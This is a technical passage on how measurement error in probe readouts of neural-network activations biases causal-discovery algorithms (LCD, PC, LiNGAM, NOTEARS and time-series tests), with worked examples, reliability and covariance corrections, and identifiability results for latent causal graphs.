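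Measurement error can also reverse an arrow. In the chain, $z_3$ correlates at 0.8 with $z_2$, so an exact measurement of $z_3$ tracks $z_2$ as closely as a measurement of $z_2$ with reliability 0.64. If $x_2$ is less reliable than that, holding $z_3$ fixed removes more of the dependence between $z_1$ and $x_2$ than holding $x_2$ fixed removes of the dependence between $z_1$ and $z_3$. The data then look more like $z_1 \to z_3 \to z_2$ than the true chain.

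Blom, Klimovskaia and colleagues (2018), in *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery*, show that measurement error can make an algorithm called Local Causal Discovery (LCD) reverse an arrow. LCD starts from a variable that nothing else in the data can cause, such as an experimental treatment. It looks for a second variable that, when conditioned on, makes the treatment independent of a third, and then draws an arrow from the second to the third. In the paper's example, the treatment causes a middle variable, which causes a last one. With 100 samples and 40 per cent of the middle measurement's variance due to error, the treatment and the middle measurement have a partial correlation of 0.19 given the last variable. This is just under the significance threshold of 0.20, so LCD treats them as independent and draws the arrow from the last variable to the middle one. With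 1,000 samples the threshold falls to 0.06, and LCD finds no independence and draws no arrow. Two laboratories could therefore study the same system with the same instrument and get different graphs because one collected more data.

Geneticists ran into this problem with the causal inference test, a widely used method. The test uses a gene that affects one trait to determine whether that trait affects another, and it requires the gene and the second trait to be independent given the first. According to *Orienting the causal relationship between imprecisely measured traits using GWAS summary data* (Hemani, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017), conditioning on the measured first trait leaves a covariance between the gene and the second trait equal to their original covariance times $1 - D$, where $D$ is the reliability of the measurement. Any imprecision therefore violates the requirement. The paper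 finds that the test can return the wrong causal direction, with more confidence in larger samples.

This kind of test accepts a causal relation only if mediation is complete, which it checks by looking for an independence. The correlation left over from measurement error, which adds an edge in PC, can therefore make this test miss a true relation. *Efficient and accurate causal inference with hidden confounders from genome-transcriptome variation data* suggests this may be why a traditional test did badly at finding gene regulation in simulated data.

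### Methods that use non-Gaussian noise

With Gaussian noise, correlations can't distinguish $z_1 \to z_2$ from $z_2 \to z_1$. *LiNGAM*, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, uses non-Gaussian noise to tell them apart. If $z_1$ causes $z_2$, regressing $z_2$ on $z_1$ leaves a residual that is independent of $z_1$. When the noise is non-Gaussian, regressing $z_1$ on $z_2$ leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with $z_2$ but still depends on it. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* describes this independence between the noise and the causes as important to the whole family of methods.

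Measurement error in the cause can break a test that chooses an edge's direction by checking whether the regression residual is independent of the regressor. Suppose $z_1$ causes $z_2$, but $z_2$ is regressed on $x_1 = z_1 + u$, where $u$ is measurement error. The slope is too small, so the residual contains some of both $z_1$ and $u$, as does $x_1$. Zhang and colleagues show this in a simulation with uniformly distributed variables. The residual was independent of the regressor when they used the true cause, but visibly dependent on it when they used the noisy one. Neither direction then passes the test. An algorithm that has to choose picks the direction whose residual looks less dependent, which can be the wrong direction.

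How much measurement error it takes to produce a wrong edge depends on the method. *Pairwise Measures of Causal Direction in the Epidemiology of Sleep Problems* reports that measures that compare the two directions for a single pair of variables are quite robust. A simple measure of this kind, which compares the averages of $x^2y$ and $xy^2$, shows why they can be. Suppose $x$ causes $y$, the two correlate positively at $\rho$, and $x$ is skewed to the right. With both variables scaled to variance 1, the average of $x^2y$ is $1/\rho$ times the average of $xy^2$, so the variable squared in the larger average is the cause. Independent errors affect this comparison only through the scaling, and the measure picks the wrong direction only if the reliability of the cause is less than $\rho^2$ times the reliability of the effect.

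If the two measurements are equally reliable, this measure never reverses in a large sample. For it to reverse at a correlation of 0.3, the measurement of the cause would have to be less than a tenth as reliable as that of the effect. At a correlation of 0.8, it would only have to be less than 0.64 times as reliable, and two probes of ordinary quality could differ by that much. The guarantee also requires errors that are independent of the features and of each other. Probes that read the same activation have cross-loadings and shared error, so the robustness reported for questionnaires doesn't automatically apply to them.

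### Scores, squared errors and scale

*Score-based* algorithms search for the graph that best balances fit against the number of edges. Under a common score, the Bayesian information criterion, a new edge adds $-\tfrac{n}{2}\ln(1-\rho_p^2)$ for improved fit and subtracts a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln n$, where $n$ is the sample size and $\rho_p$ the partial correlation. With 1,000 texts, the false edge with partial correlation 0.35 adds 64.5 and subtracts 3.5, so replacing independence tests with a score doesn't avoid the problem.

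In 2016, Richard Scheines and Joseph Ramsey tested FGES, a fast score-based algorithm, on simulated data with Gaussian measurement error. They found that even small errors considerably reduced its accuracy.

More data can still improve a graph up to a point, because a larger sample reveals true edges as well as false ones, and the true ones are usually stronger. If neighbours in a weaker chain correlate at only 0.3 and every measurement has a reliability of 0.2, the measured correlation between neighbours is 0.06, which is too weak to detect in 100 texts but easy to detect in 5,000. The false partial correlation between the ends is only 0.014, which typically becomes significant at about 18,000 texts.

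The arrows are more likely to be wrong. At 5,000 texts, the plain correlation between the two ends of the chain, 0.018, isn't significant either, so PC would delete the edge between them without conditioning on anything and wrongly orient the chain as a collider. With typical data, PC would get the right answer only between about 12,000 and 18,000 texts. When effects are stronger, the false edge appears with far fewer texts. In the original chain, with all three reliabilities at 0.7, it typically becomes significant at about 100.

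*Continuous optimisation* methods, such as NOTEARS, treat the graph as a matrix of weights and adjust all of them at once, usually to minimise the total squared error of predicting each variable from its causes. Minimising this error makes the resulting graph depend on the variables' scales. For two variables with variances $v_1$ and $v_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the total is $v_1 + v_2(1-\rho^2)$ if the arrow runs from the first to the second, and $v_2 + v_1(1-\rho^2)$ if it runs the other way. The total is always smaller when the arrow runs from the variable with less variance to the one with more.

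Classical error adds variance. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ both have variance 1 and only the measurement of $z_1$ contains error, at a reliability of 0.7, the variance of that measurement is 1.43 and the method points the arrow from effect to cause. A probe's scale is arbitrary, since it depends on the penalty used in fitting and on whether the researcher takes the logistic output or the sum before it. Doubling one probe's output can reverse an arrow. Standardising the readouts prevents this but removes the only information about direction that the squared error contained.

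### Time series

When measurements come in sequence, an analyst can test whether one variable's past helps predict a second variable's present better than the second variable's own past does alone. If it does, the analyst draws a lagged edge from the first to the second. Probe readouts from successive sentences of a text could be used this way.

Suppose a customer's dissatisfaction in one sentence correlates at 0.8 with their dissatisfaction in the next. Rude wording correlates at 0.8 with dissatisfaction in the same sentence and has no effect on anything later. Current rudeness, current dissatisfaction and dissatisfaction in the next sentence then have the same correlations as the three-variable chain. If every readout has a reliability of 0.7, rudeness has a partial correlation of 0.20 with the next sentence's dissatisfaction after controlling for current dissatisfaction, and the analyst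 wrongly concludes that rudeness in one sentence increases dissatisfaction in the next. Controlling for the previous sentence's dissatisfaction as well lowers the partial correlation only to 0.16.

Errors that persist from one sentence to the next create lagged edges even between unrelated features. Suppose two features are independent, their values in one sentence don't predict their values in the next, and their readouts again have a reliability of 0.7. If both readouts contain the same error, and this error correlates at 0.5 with its value in the next sentence, each readout predicts the other's next value with a partial correlation of 0.11, which is 3.5 standard errors from zero over 1,000 sentences. Probe errors probably persist, because topic and style cause many of them and change slowly within a text.

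### An upper bound on the error

If the errors were independent and the analyst knew their variances, subtracting them from the measured variances would restore the true covariance matrix. The error variances are usually unknown, but Blom and colleagues found that the data sometimes limit how large they can be.

Their method looks for four measured variables that depend on each other only through a single hidden variable. In that case, the three products of covariances that pair off the four variables are equal: $\Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{34} = \Sigma_{13}\Sigma_{24} = \Sigma_{14}\Sigma_{23}$. The analyst then subtracts an amount $u$ from the variance of one variable, say the second, until the partial correlations of the others given that variable vanish. This happens at

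$$u^* = \Sigma_{22} - \frac{\Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{23}}{\Sigma_{13}},$$

and the error variance can't be larger than $u^*$.

In the chain of noisy numbers, the measured variance of $x_2$ is 1.43 and the fraction is 0.8 × 0.8/0.64 = 1, so the bound is 0.43, which equals the error variance. For $x_1$ the same calculation gives 0.79, because it can't separate measurement error from the part of $z_1$ that is unrelated to $z_2$. With the least-squares probes, the bound for the middle readout is −0.04. Classical error can't produce a negative bound, so the method doesn't apply to such probes, although the negative value is a useful sign that their error isn't classical.

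Given an upper bound on the error variance, Blom and colleagues calculate the partial correlation for every variance from zero to that bound. They treat two variables as dependent if the smallest value exceeds a chosen threshold, as independent if the largest falls below it, and leave the question open otherwise. The method assumes that no real dependence is weaker than the threshold.

In 200 simulation runs with 15 variables and 10,000 data points, the method found a wrong bound in 3 runs and no bound in another 39. The correction significantly increased the share of LCD's findings that were right. However, the simulated data met the method's requirement that errors be independent and Gaussian with equal variance.

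The researchers also tried the method on measurements of signalling proteins in human kidney cells, where experimenters had raised the level of one protein at a time. They found a bound of 0.14 on the error variance, while proteins with strong signals typically had variances above 1. To check the arrows, they counted one protein as a cause of another if raising the first changed the second. LCD with the correction did significantly better than random guessing, while LCD with the same threshold on uncorrected partial correlations did not. But ordinary significance tests without the correction did about as well as the corrected method, and none of the differences between methods was significant. The strong signals had so little error that there may have been little to correct, so the experiment doesn't establish that the method helps on real data.

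## Estimating the error of a probe and correcting for it

Blom and colleagues' method gives an upper bound on the error without using repeated measurements or labels. An analyst who can measure the same value twice, or who has correct labels for some of the texts, can estimate the error itself and try to remove its effect.

### Measuring the same value twice

Suppose an analyst has two measurements of one true value, $x_1 = z + u_1$ and $x_2 = z + u_2$, whose errors are independent of $z$ and of each other. The measurements have only $z$ in common, so their covariance is the variance of $z$. Dividing it by the variance of the first measurement gives that measurement's reliability:

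$$\lambda_1 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, x_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_1)}.$$

*Breakdown Reliability for Saturated Fixed-Effect Inference* (2026) notes that this works even if one measurement is noisier than the other. If they are equally noisy, the reliability is their correlation. A third measurement on the same scale allows a check, because all three pairwise covariances should be equal. However, the check can't detect an error that all three measurements share, because such an error raises every covariance by the same amount.

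When a measurement is an average over many items, the analyst can split the items into two halves and correlate the two averages. This is *split-half reliability*. Each half contains fewer items than the whole and is therefore noisier. The Spearman–Brown formula adjusts for this:

$$\lambda = \frac{2r}{1 + r},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the halves. A correlation of 0.5 implies a reliability of 0.67 for the full measurement. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) applies the formula to scores computed from people's written answers, by scoring the two halves of each answer separately.

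With both reliabilities in hand, the analyst can invert Spearman's formula for the observed correlation:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\lambda_x \lambda_y}}.$$

*Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (Basavaraj and Kumar, 2026) applied these tools to attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one token to another. A head reads a "value vector" from each token and outputs a weighted sum of these vectors. Part of the output usually points along the current token's own value vector. To test whether the strength of this alignment predicts the effect of removing the aligned part, Basavaraj and Kumar measured the alignment for every head, then removed the aligned part from one head at a time and recorded the change in the model's prediction error.

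The split-half reliabilities came from measuring everything on two separate sets of 64 documents. Alignment had a reliability of at least 0.99 in all three models. The effect of the removal had a reliability of 0.80 in GPT-2 but only 0.53 in Pythia-410M and 0.42 in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-160M, the correlation between alignment and effect was 0.149. Dividing this by √(0.419 × 0.994), or 0.645, to correct for measurement error gave 0.231.

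They call the 0.231 a diagnostic, not a calibrated estimate. The 0.149 comes from averages over both sets of documents, while the reliabilities describe one set, so the division corrects too much. The Spearman–Brown adjustment raises the reliability from 0.42 to 0.59, which lowers the corrected correlation to about 0.19. Neither correction strengthens the evidence for a relation, because each scales up the standard error (about 0.08 for the raw correlation, with 144 heads) along with the estimate. Changes of procedure mattered more than either correction. A related alignment statistic correlated with the effect at 0.49 in an earlier run and at 0.19 in the final one.

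### Corrected correlations above 1

Spearman's correction can return impossible values. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied it to two scores for how hard a training image is for a network, each averaged over two training runs. In 70 of 100 image classes, the corrected correlation was greater than 1 in absolute value, and the largest was about 24,000. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and dividing by a number close to zero can give a very large result. Li and Ni prove that the correction's mean squared error is infinite even if the analyst estimates the reliabilities from separate runs.

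Their remedy is to correct only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then to divide by upper confidence limits instead of the estimates. In simulations with 50 units and reliabilities of 0.2, this rule led to no correction 87 per cent of the time. With 500 units, that figure dropped to 12 per cent, and the mean squared error fell from 0.105 to 0.048. An analyst who skips such a test may be misled. Moss (2019) warns in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* that a corrected value above 1 can look like proof that two variables are the same when sampling variability explains it equally well.

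Probes rarely have this problem, since running a network on thousands more texts takes little compute. They have a worse problem that persists even in an infinite sample. In the two-number example, the readouts of the two least-squares probes correlate at 0.69, and each has a squared correlation of 0.53 with its concept. With 0.53 as the reliability, Spearman's correction gives 0.69/0.53, or 1.29, but the true correlation is 0.50. The formula assumes that errors only weaken a correlation, whereas cross-loading and shared error have strengthened this one.

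When the corrected value is impossible, the analyst can at least tell that something is wrong. If the noise variance in the example is 0.25 instead of 1, the readouts correlate at 0.59, the squared correlations are 0.81, and the corrected value is 0.73. That value looks plausible but is further from the truth than the raw 0.59.

### What a second measurement has to change

The squared correlation with the concept requires labels. Without them, an analyst needs replicates, meaning repeated measurements with independent errors. Suppose two equally noisy measurements have reliability $\lambda$, and their errors correlate at $c$. The measurements then correlate at

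$$\lambda + (1 - \lambda)c,$$

which exceeds the reliability whenever $c$ is positive.

A tempting shortcut is to fit two probes for the same concept on different halves of the training texts and correlate their readouts on new texts. Both probes read the same activations. As the training halves grow, their weights converge, $c$ approaches 1, and the readouts correlate almost perfectly even if the real reliability is 0.5. The procedure measures how much the weights depend on the training sample, which is only a small part of the error. Other kinds of replicate change more:

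| Second measurement | What changes | Error that can remain in both |
|---|---|---|
| Another probe on the same activation | The weights | Everything else in the activation |
| Another layer | The processing between the layers | Whatever the earlier layer passed on |
| Another token position | The token, and how much text precedes it | Topic, style and the text both tokens can draw on |
| A paraphrase | The wording | Topic and facts, such as a late delivery |
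| A separately trained network | The network's weights | Texts that mislead most networks |

Probe readings from different layers make poor replicates because each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it received, so much of the error in one layer's activation remains in the next. Paraphrases are better for detecting probes that rely on particular words, as long as the rewording doesn't change how dissatisfied the customer sounds.

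Probes share errors even when they are fitted to separately trained networks, which seem like the safest choice. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) fitted probes for truth to 15 open models and recorded which false claims each probe accepted as true. On average, the errors of two models' probes correlated at 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the errors in the models' written answers. With difference-of-means probes, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. These are correlations between yes-or-no errors, but if the errors of continuous readouts also correlated at 0.28, two readouts with a reliability of 0.5 would correlate at 0.64, instead of the 0.5 expected if their errors were independent.

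Networks probably differ in how they react to irrelevant detail. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put nonsense words in front of test questions and measured how much each model's accuracy changed on each question. On one benchmark, the average correlation of these changes between models was zero. Shared errors may therefore come mostly from the content of the text. A second network also has its own latent features, so agreement between two networks is evidence more about the text than about what either one represents.

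Shared error also affects the correlation between different quantities. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that a model's uncertainty about a question correlated at 0.66 with the size of the change in its accuracy when they computed both from the same trials, but at 0.21 when they used separate trials. Li and Ni avoided this problem by taking their two difficulty scores from separate training runs. The equivalent for probes is to read dissatisfaction from one network and lateness from another.

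This removes shared error but not cross-loading. Suppose two networks both encode the concepts as in the two-number example, with noise of variance 1 that is independent between the networks, and we use the same least-squares probes on each. The dissatisfaction readout from one network correlates at 0.454 with the lateness readout from the other, and the two dissatisfaction readouts correlate at 0.558. The corrected correlation is 0.454/0.558, or 0.81, but the true correlation between the concepts is still 0.50. Each readout measures a mixture of the two concepts, and Spearman's correction recovers the correlation between the mixtures.

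Replicates can also correct a slope. If $x_2$ is a second measurement of the predictor, the slope of $y$ on the true value is

$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_2, y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(x_2, x_1)},$$

because the error in $x_2$ is unrelated to both $y$ and $x_1$. Economists call $x_2$ an *instrument*. The correction that Canen and Enamorado applied to the German speeches obtains one without any labels. It splits the texts into two groups, finds the most similar text in the second group for each text in the first, and uses the similar text's score as $x_2$.

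In their simulations, when each text had its own error, the method roughly halved the slope's typical error with 50,000 texts and little noise, from 0.173 to 0.087. When the error came from a disturbance to the scoring formula, which affected every text, the method only reduced the slope's typical error from 1.011 to 0.922 at medium noise. A fixed linear probe resembles the second case because its weights are the same for every text, so texts with similar activations get similar errors.

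### Correcting with a labelled sample

Labels let the analyst compare readouts directly with the recorded values. Regression calibration replaces a noisy measurement with the best prediction of the true value, using an equation fitted to labeled data. Random noise in the labels is harmless because the label is the outcome in that equation. Boe and colleagues, for example, had no exact record of potassium intake, so they used the amount in people's urine, which is noisy but right on average.

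The labelled texts have to come from the same population as the rest. The best prediction of dissatisfaction depends on how common it is and what it occurs with, so an equation fitted to reviews of phones may be wrong for reviews of hotels. The analyst also has to account for the uncertainty in the prediction equation. In the potassium study, ignoring it lowered the standard error from 0.66 to 0.59.

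A predictor that lies on the causal path creates a dilemma. Boe and colleagues give the example of body mass index, which helps predict how much energy people consume and so belongs in both equations. But if eating more causes disease partly by raising body mass, holding body mass fixed removes part of the effect under study. This dilemma is hard to avoid with a probe, because its prediction equation uses the whole activation, including whatever the activation encodes about intermediate causes.

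Even accurate classifiers can need correcting. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues show in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (2024) that when measurement error is about as important as sampling error, ordinary confidence intervals have the right width but are centred on the wrong value. Their correction for yes-or-no variables estimates the false-positive rate from a small labelled sample and subtracts the resulting bias. They tested it on job advertisements that a language model had classified, with high accuracy, by whether they offered remote work. When they related remote work to wages within occupations, most of the uncorrected estimates fell outside the corrected confidence intervals.

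*Prediction-powered inference* is a family of methods that combine a small labelled sample with a large unlabelled one and assume nothing about the kind of error. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, study a simple version:

$$\hat\theta = \hat\gamma_{\text{unlabelled}} + \left(\hat\theta_{\text{labelled}} - \hat\gamma_{\text{labelled}}\right).$$

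Here $\hat\gamma$ is the estimate from readouts and $\hat\theta_{\text{labelled}}$ is the estimate from labels. Suppose the dissatisfaction and lateness readouts correlate at 0.69 in 100,000 unlabelled reviews. In 500 labelled reviews, the readouts correlate at 0.67 and the labels at 0.48. The readout correlation is therefore 0.19 too high in the labelled reviews, so the combined estimate is 0.69 − 0.19 = 0.50.

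The same formula works for partial correlations and regression slopes. It is valid in large samples, however poor the probe is, as long as the labelled texts are a random sample and the researcher didn't also use them to fit the probe. A tuned version multiplies both readout estimates by a factor learned from the data, so that a bad probe gets little weight. Kluger and colleagues ran a test on house prices in which 1,500 of 40,000 locations were fully measured. Satellite predictions alone gave a biased coefficient for night-time light, while the fully measured locations alone gave an unbiased but very variable one. The combined estimate was approximately unbiased and less variable.

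### Correcting the covariance matrix

For a causal graph, the analyst needs the relations among all the concepts at once. The readouts are $r = Mz + W^\top e$, where $M$ contains the gains and cross-loadings. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the concepts and $\Psi$ that of the errors, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r) = M\Sigma M^\top + \Psi, \qquad \Sigma = M^{-1}\left(\mathrm{Cov}(r) - \Psi\right)(M^{-1})^\top.$$

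To estimate $M$ and $\Psi$, the analyst regresses each readout on the labels of all the concepts, using texts that were not used to fit the probes. The slopes are the entries of $M$, and the covariances of the residuals are the entries of $\Psi$. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) does this for a single variable, household wealth predicted from satellite images. It estimates the gain on held-out data and divides by it. Lee and Chen's calibrated estimator makes a similar adjustment while fitting the predictor.

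For the least-squares probes in the two-number example, $\mathrm{Cov}(r)$ has variances of 0.533 and a covariance of 0.367. The errors contribute 0.236 to each variance and 0.124 to the covariance. Subtracting these contributions leaves 0.298 and 0.242, and multiplying by the inverse of $M$ on both sides gives the correct variances of 1 and covariance of 0.50.

Unlike a prediction equation, $M$ and $\Psi$ don't depend on how the concepts are correlated. On reviews where lateness and dissatisfaction are independent, the readouts correlate at 0.53, and correcting them with the same $M$ and $\Psi$ reduces this to zero. But $e$ contains every feature the researcher hasn't labelled, so a correction learned on one kind of text can fail on another where those features behave differently.

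The analyst can then run an ordinary algorithm such as PC on the corrected matrix, as Zhang and colleagues observed in their 2017 paper on measurement error. *Anchored Causal Inference in the Presence of Measurement Error* (Saeed, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proves that, given enough data, this approach finds everything PC could have found from the true values. The paper applies the approach to gene activity in single cells, where instruments often record zero for active genes. It assumes that each measurement depends on only one true variable and that the form of the error is known, so an analyst using probes has to remove cross-loading and shared error first.

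Inverting $M$ magnifies errors when two probes measure nearly the same mixture. When both gains are 1 and both cross-loadings are 0.29, as after training at a correlation of 0.5, the inversion multiplies any error in the difference between the two readouts by about 1.4. After training at a correlation of 0.9, the cross-loadings are 0.76 and the factor is about 4. At a training correlation of 1, $M$ has no inverse.

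Subtracting $\Psi$ can leave a matrix that isn't a valid covariance matrix, for instance one with a negative variance. Saeed and colleagues then mix in just enough of the uncorrected matrix to make the result valid, which brings back some of the measurement error.

The usual independence test, Fisher's Z, is also wrong for a corrected matrix, because corrected partial correlations vary more from sample to sample than ordinary ones. In the chain with neighbouring correlations of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.7, the corrected partial correlation between the two ends is zero on average. But its standard error is 3.05 times the one Fisher's Z assumes, even when the error variances are known exactly. Applying Fisher's Z to the corrected matrix would therefore keep the false edge between the ends about 52 per cent of the time, at any large sample size, instead of the intended 5 per cent. Saeed and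 colleagues derive a test with the right standard error, but in this chain it needs about nine times as many texts to be as precise as a test on error-free values.

Errors in the estimates from the labelled sample are harder to notice, because running the network on more unlabelled texts doesn't reduce them. With 200 labelled texts, an estimated error variance is typically off by about 10 per cent. If the estimate for the middle variable in the chain is 10 per cent too low, the corrected partial correlation between the ends is 0.07 instead of zero. With 100,000 unlabelled texts, that is about seven standard errors from zero, even using the wider standard error.

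The bootstrap carries this uncertainty into the independence tests. The analyst resamples the labelled and unlabelled texts separately, with replacement, then re-estimates $M$ and $\Psi$, corrects the matrix and recomputes every partial correlation. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the spread of each partial correlation replaces Fisher's standard error in the tests. Rerunning PC on each corrected matrix also gives the share of runs in which each edge appears. An edge with a high share is stable under resampling, but it could still be an artefact of a wrong assumption, such as a concept missing from the regression.

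### Whether the labels make the probe unnecessary

One objection to all the label-based corrections is that an analyst with labels for every concept could run PC on the labels and ignore the probes. The objection has some force if the labelled texts come from the population of interest. When the matrix correction is applied to the labelled sample itself, it returns the covariance matrix of the labels, including the effects of any labelling mistakes. If an automatic labeller is right 90 per cent of the time, the input to PC therefore contains misclassified concepts whether or not the analyst uses probes.

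The usual reply is that labels are scarce. Battaglia and colleagues point out that there is typically far more data than people can reliably code by hand. The unlabelled texts help more when the probe is less noisy, and the two-number example gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose the analyst wants the covariance between dissatisfaction and lateness, has unlimited unlabelled reviews, and the variables are Gaussian. Tuned prediction-powered inference is then as precise as having 1.5 times as many labels when the noise variance is 1, and 3.4 times as many when it is 0.25. The matrix correction is less dependable. At the lower noise, its variance is less than half that of the labels alone, but at the higher noise it is 2.4 times that of the labels alone, so in that case the analyst would do better to discard the probes. The matrix correction is mainly useful for new texts that nobody has labelled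 and in which the concepts may be correlated differently.

Labels record properties of the text, but a researcher may want to know what the network represents. The network may represent something else, as the Othello model did with "mine" and "yours". Every correction based on labels treats any such difference as error and removes it. These corrections can therefore bring the readout graph closer to the world graph. But nobody can label latent features, so recovering the relations among them requires assumptions about the errors or experiments on the network.

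## When a causal graph behind noisy measurements can be identified

An analyst who knows the error variance of each readout can subtract that error variance and run an ordinary algorithm such as PC. Without labels, the error variances are unknown, and several causal graphs may fit the same data. A graph is *identifiable* if no other graph could have produced the data under the stated assumptions. Most identifiability results require either several measurements of each feature or non-Gaussian features, and most also require independent measurement errors. Identifiability results describe what an analyst could learn from an unlimited sample.

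### Several measurements of each feature

Suppose four readouts measure the same feature, each with its own independent error. The readouts all have variance 1, and they correlate with the feature at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. These correlations are their *loadings*, and the correlation between any two readouts is the product of their loadings. The first two therefore correlate at 0.72 and the last two at 0.42, and the product of these correlations is 0.302. The other two ways of pairing the readouts, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56, give the same result because each multiplies the same four loadings. These equalities are *tetrad constraints*, and Blom and colleagues' bound on the error also relies on them.

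If the errors of the first two readouts have a covariance of 0.1, those readouts correlate at 0.82 instead of 0.72. The first product rises to 0.344 while the others stay at 0.302, so the analyst can detect the shared error without observing the feature or knowing any error variance.

*Learning the Structure of Linear Latent Variable Models* (Silva, Scheines and colleagues, 2006) builds a search procedure on these constraints. The procedure looks for *pure indicators*, measurements that each depend on only one latent variable and have errors independent of all other errors. It assumes linear relations, a graph without loops, no accidental cancellation of effects, and no effect of any measurement on a latent variable. When two readouts measure one feature and two measure another, generally only one of the tetrad equalities holds. The procedure uses such patterns in sets of six readouts to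 infer which readouts don't share a hidden cause. It sorts the readouts into clusters, discards readouts that violate the constraints, and keeps only clusters of at least three.

Pure indicators also let an analyst condition on an unobserved feature. Consider a chain in which lateness causes dissatisfaction, which causes refund requests, with neighbouring features correlated at 0.8 and every readout at a reliability of 0.7. Conditioning on one dissatisfaction readout leaves a false partial correlation of 0.20 between the lateness and refund readouts. With a second dissatisfaction readout, the analyst can instead compare two products of correlations. The first multiplies the correlation between the lateness and refund readouts by the correlation between the two dissatisfaction readouts, giving 0.448 × 0.7 = 0.314. The second multiplies the correlation between the lateness readout and one dissatisfaction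 readout by the correlation between the refund readout and the other, giving 0.56 × 0.56 = 0.314. The products match because dissatisfaction accounts for the whole relation between lateness and refund requests. They would differ if lateness also had a direct effect on refund requests.

Running PC with such tests recovers the *Markov equivalence class* of the latent variables, the set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences (here the chain, the reversed chain and the common cause). In simulations with 200 to 10,000 samples, Silva and colleagues found that ordinary factor analysis often reported latent variables that didn't exist, especially when half of the indicators were impure. Their procedure did reasonably well at every sample size.

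### Why variables without effects are the hard case

Many datasets have only one measurement per variable. Zhang and colleagues studied this case in a 2017 paper. They assumed linear relations, independent errors of unknown size, and a measurement of every common cause. The main difficulty in this case is the *leaf*, a variable that affects no others in the graph.

Suppose dissatisfaction causes refund requests, and the analyst measures both with error:

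$$x_2 = s + n_2, \qquad x_3 = bs + n_3.$$

Here $s$ is dissatisfaction, $n_2$ is measurement error, and $n_3$ combines measurement error with everything else that makes customers ask for refunds. The same equations describe a world in which refund requests cause dissatisfaction. In that world, $s$ comes from refund requests, $n_3$ is only measurement error, and $n_2$ combines measurement error with the other causes of dissatisfaction. A leaf's other causes affect only its own measurement, as measurement error does, so the data can't separate the two. Unlike error-free data, noisy measurements of only two variables don't determine the direction of the arrow, even when the noise is non-Gaussian.

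When there are more variables, the covariances can still reveal part of the graph. *Factor analysis* describes each measurement as a weighted sum of a few shared sources plus an independent remainder. Every variable that has effects contributes a shared source, and a leaf contributes none. With $n$ variables and $l$ leaves, the condition in the paper simplifies to

$$l(l+1) > 2n.$$

Each extra leaf removes some of the model's unknowns, and the graph needs enough leaves that the covariance matrix contains more numbers than the model has unknowns. This condition requires at least 3 leaves among 4 variables, 5 among 10 and 14 among 100. A chain never meets it because a chain has only one leaf. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it holds for almost all parameter values.

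If the condition holds, factor analysis recovers the covariances of the variables with each leaf's own noise removed. Each leaf is then an exact weighted sum of its causes. If a leaf has only one cause, the two are perfectly correlated and can't be told apart using the covariances. A modified PC algorithm that skips such deterministic cases keeps every true edge and gets the edges between non-leaves right. It recovers the whole equivalence class if the graph is also sparse enough around the leaves.

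Equal measurement error variances would solve the problem. A leaf's remainder contains its own noise as well as measurement error, so the smallest remainders would belong to the variables that have effects. The analyst could then recover the equivalence class and identify the leaves, or recover the full graph if the variables' own noise is non-Gaussian. This assumption may be reasonable when one brain scanner records every variable, but it is harder to justify for probes because their scale is arbitrary. Ni makes the same objection to a related method that assumes the variables' own noise has equal variance, since rescaling one variable can violate that assumption. Measurement error can also violate it, and *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) finds that continuous optimisation with squared errors is then no longer guaranteed to return the true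 graph.

### Non-Gaussian features

If the variables' own noise is non-Gaussian, *independent component analysis* (ICA) can separate the measurements into independent sources. Measurement error makes the sources outnumber the measurements, so the analyst needs *overcomplete* ICA. In the three-variable chain, the noise specific to lateness reaches all three measurements, the noise specific to dissatisfaction reaches two, and every other source reaches only one. Lateness must come first because its measurement contains only one of the two shared sources. The measurements of dissatisfaction and refund requests each contain both, so the analyst can't tell from the data which of those two variables comes first.

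In general, Zhang and colleagues recover an ordering of groups of variables. Each group contains one variable that has effects and possibly leaves attached to it. Causes come in earlier groups than their effects, but the order within a group may remain unknown. The full graph is identifiable if every leaf has a relation to other variables that distinguishes it from the rest of its group.

Overcomplete ICA takes a lot of computation and tends to settle on poor solutions. Dai and colleagues obtain the ordering of groups from independence tests instead. In the chain, $z_3 = 0.8z_2 + e_3$, so the combination

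$$0.8x_2 - x_3$$

cancels $z_2$ and leaves only measurement error and the noise specific to refund requests. It is independent of $x_1$. By contrast, no combination of $x_1$ and $x_3$ is independent of $x_2$, and no combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is independent of $x_3$. Lateness therefore comes first and the other two tie, as before. This wouldn't work with Gaussian data, where independence only requires zero correlation, because some combination of two variables is always uncorrelated with a third. With two measurements per variable, a related test recovers the full graph.

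Yang, Kiyavash and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Latent Variable Models Subject to Measurement Error*, determine exactly how much of the graph remains ambiguous. Their proof reverses every arrow, which turns each leaf measured with error into a hidden cause without causes of its own. Any result based on the mixing of sources therefore carries over between the measurement-error and hidden-cause problems. The number of graphs that fit the data is the product of the group sizes, which is 1 × 2 = 2 for the chain. A second assumption, that no set of variables of the same size or smaller can mimic a variable's causes by coincidence, determines all the edges between groups. They also use it to prove a version of a conjecture by Zhang and colleagues about when the graph is unique.

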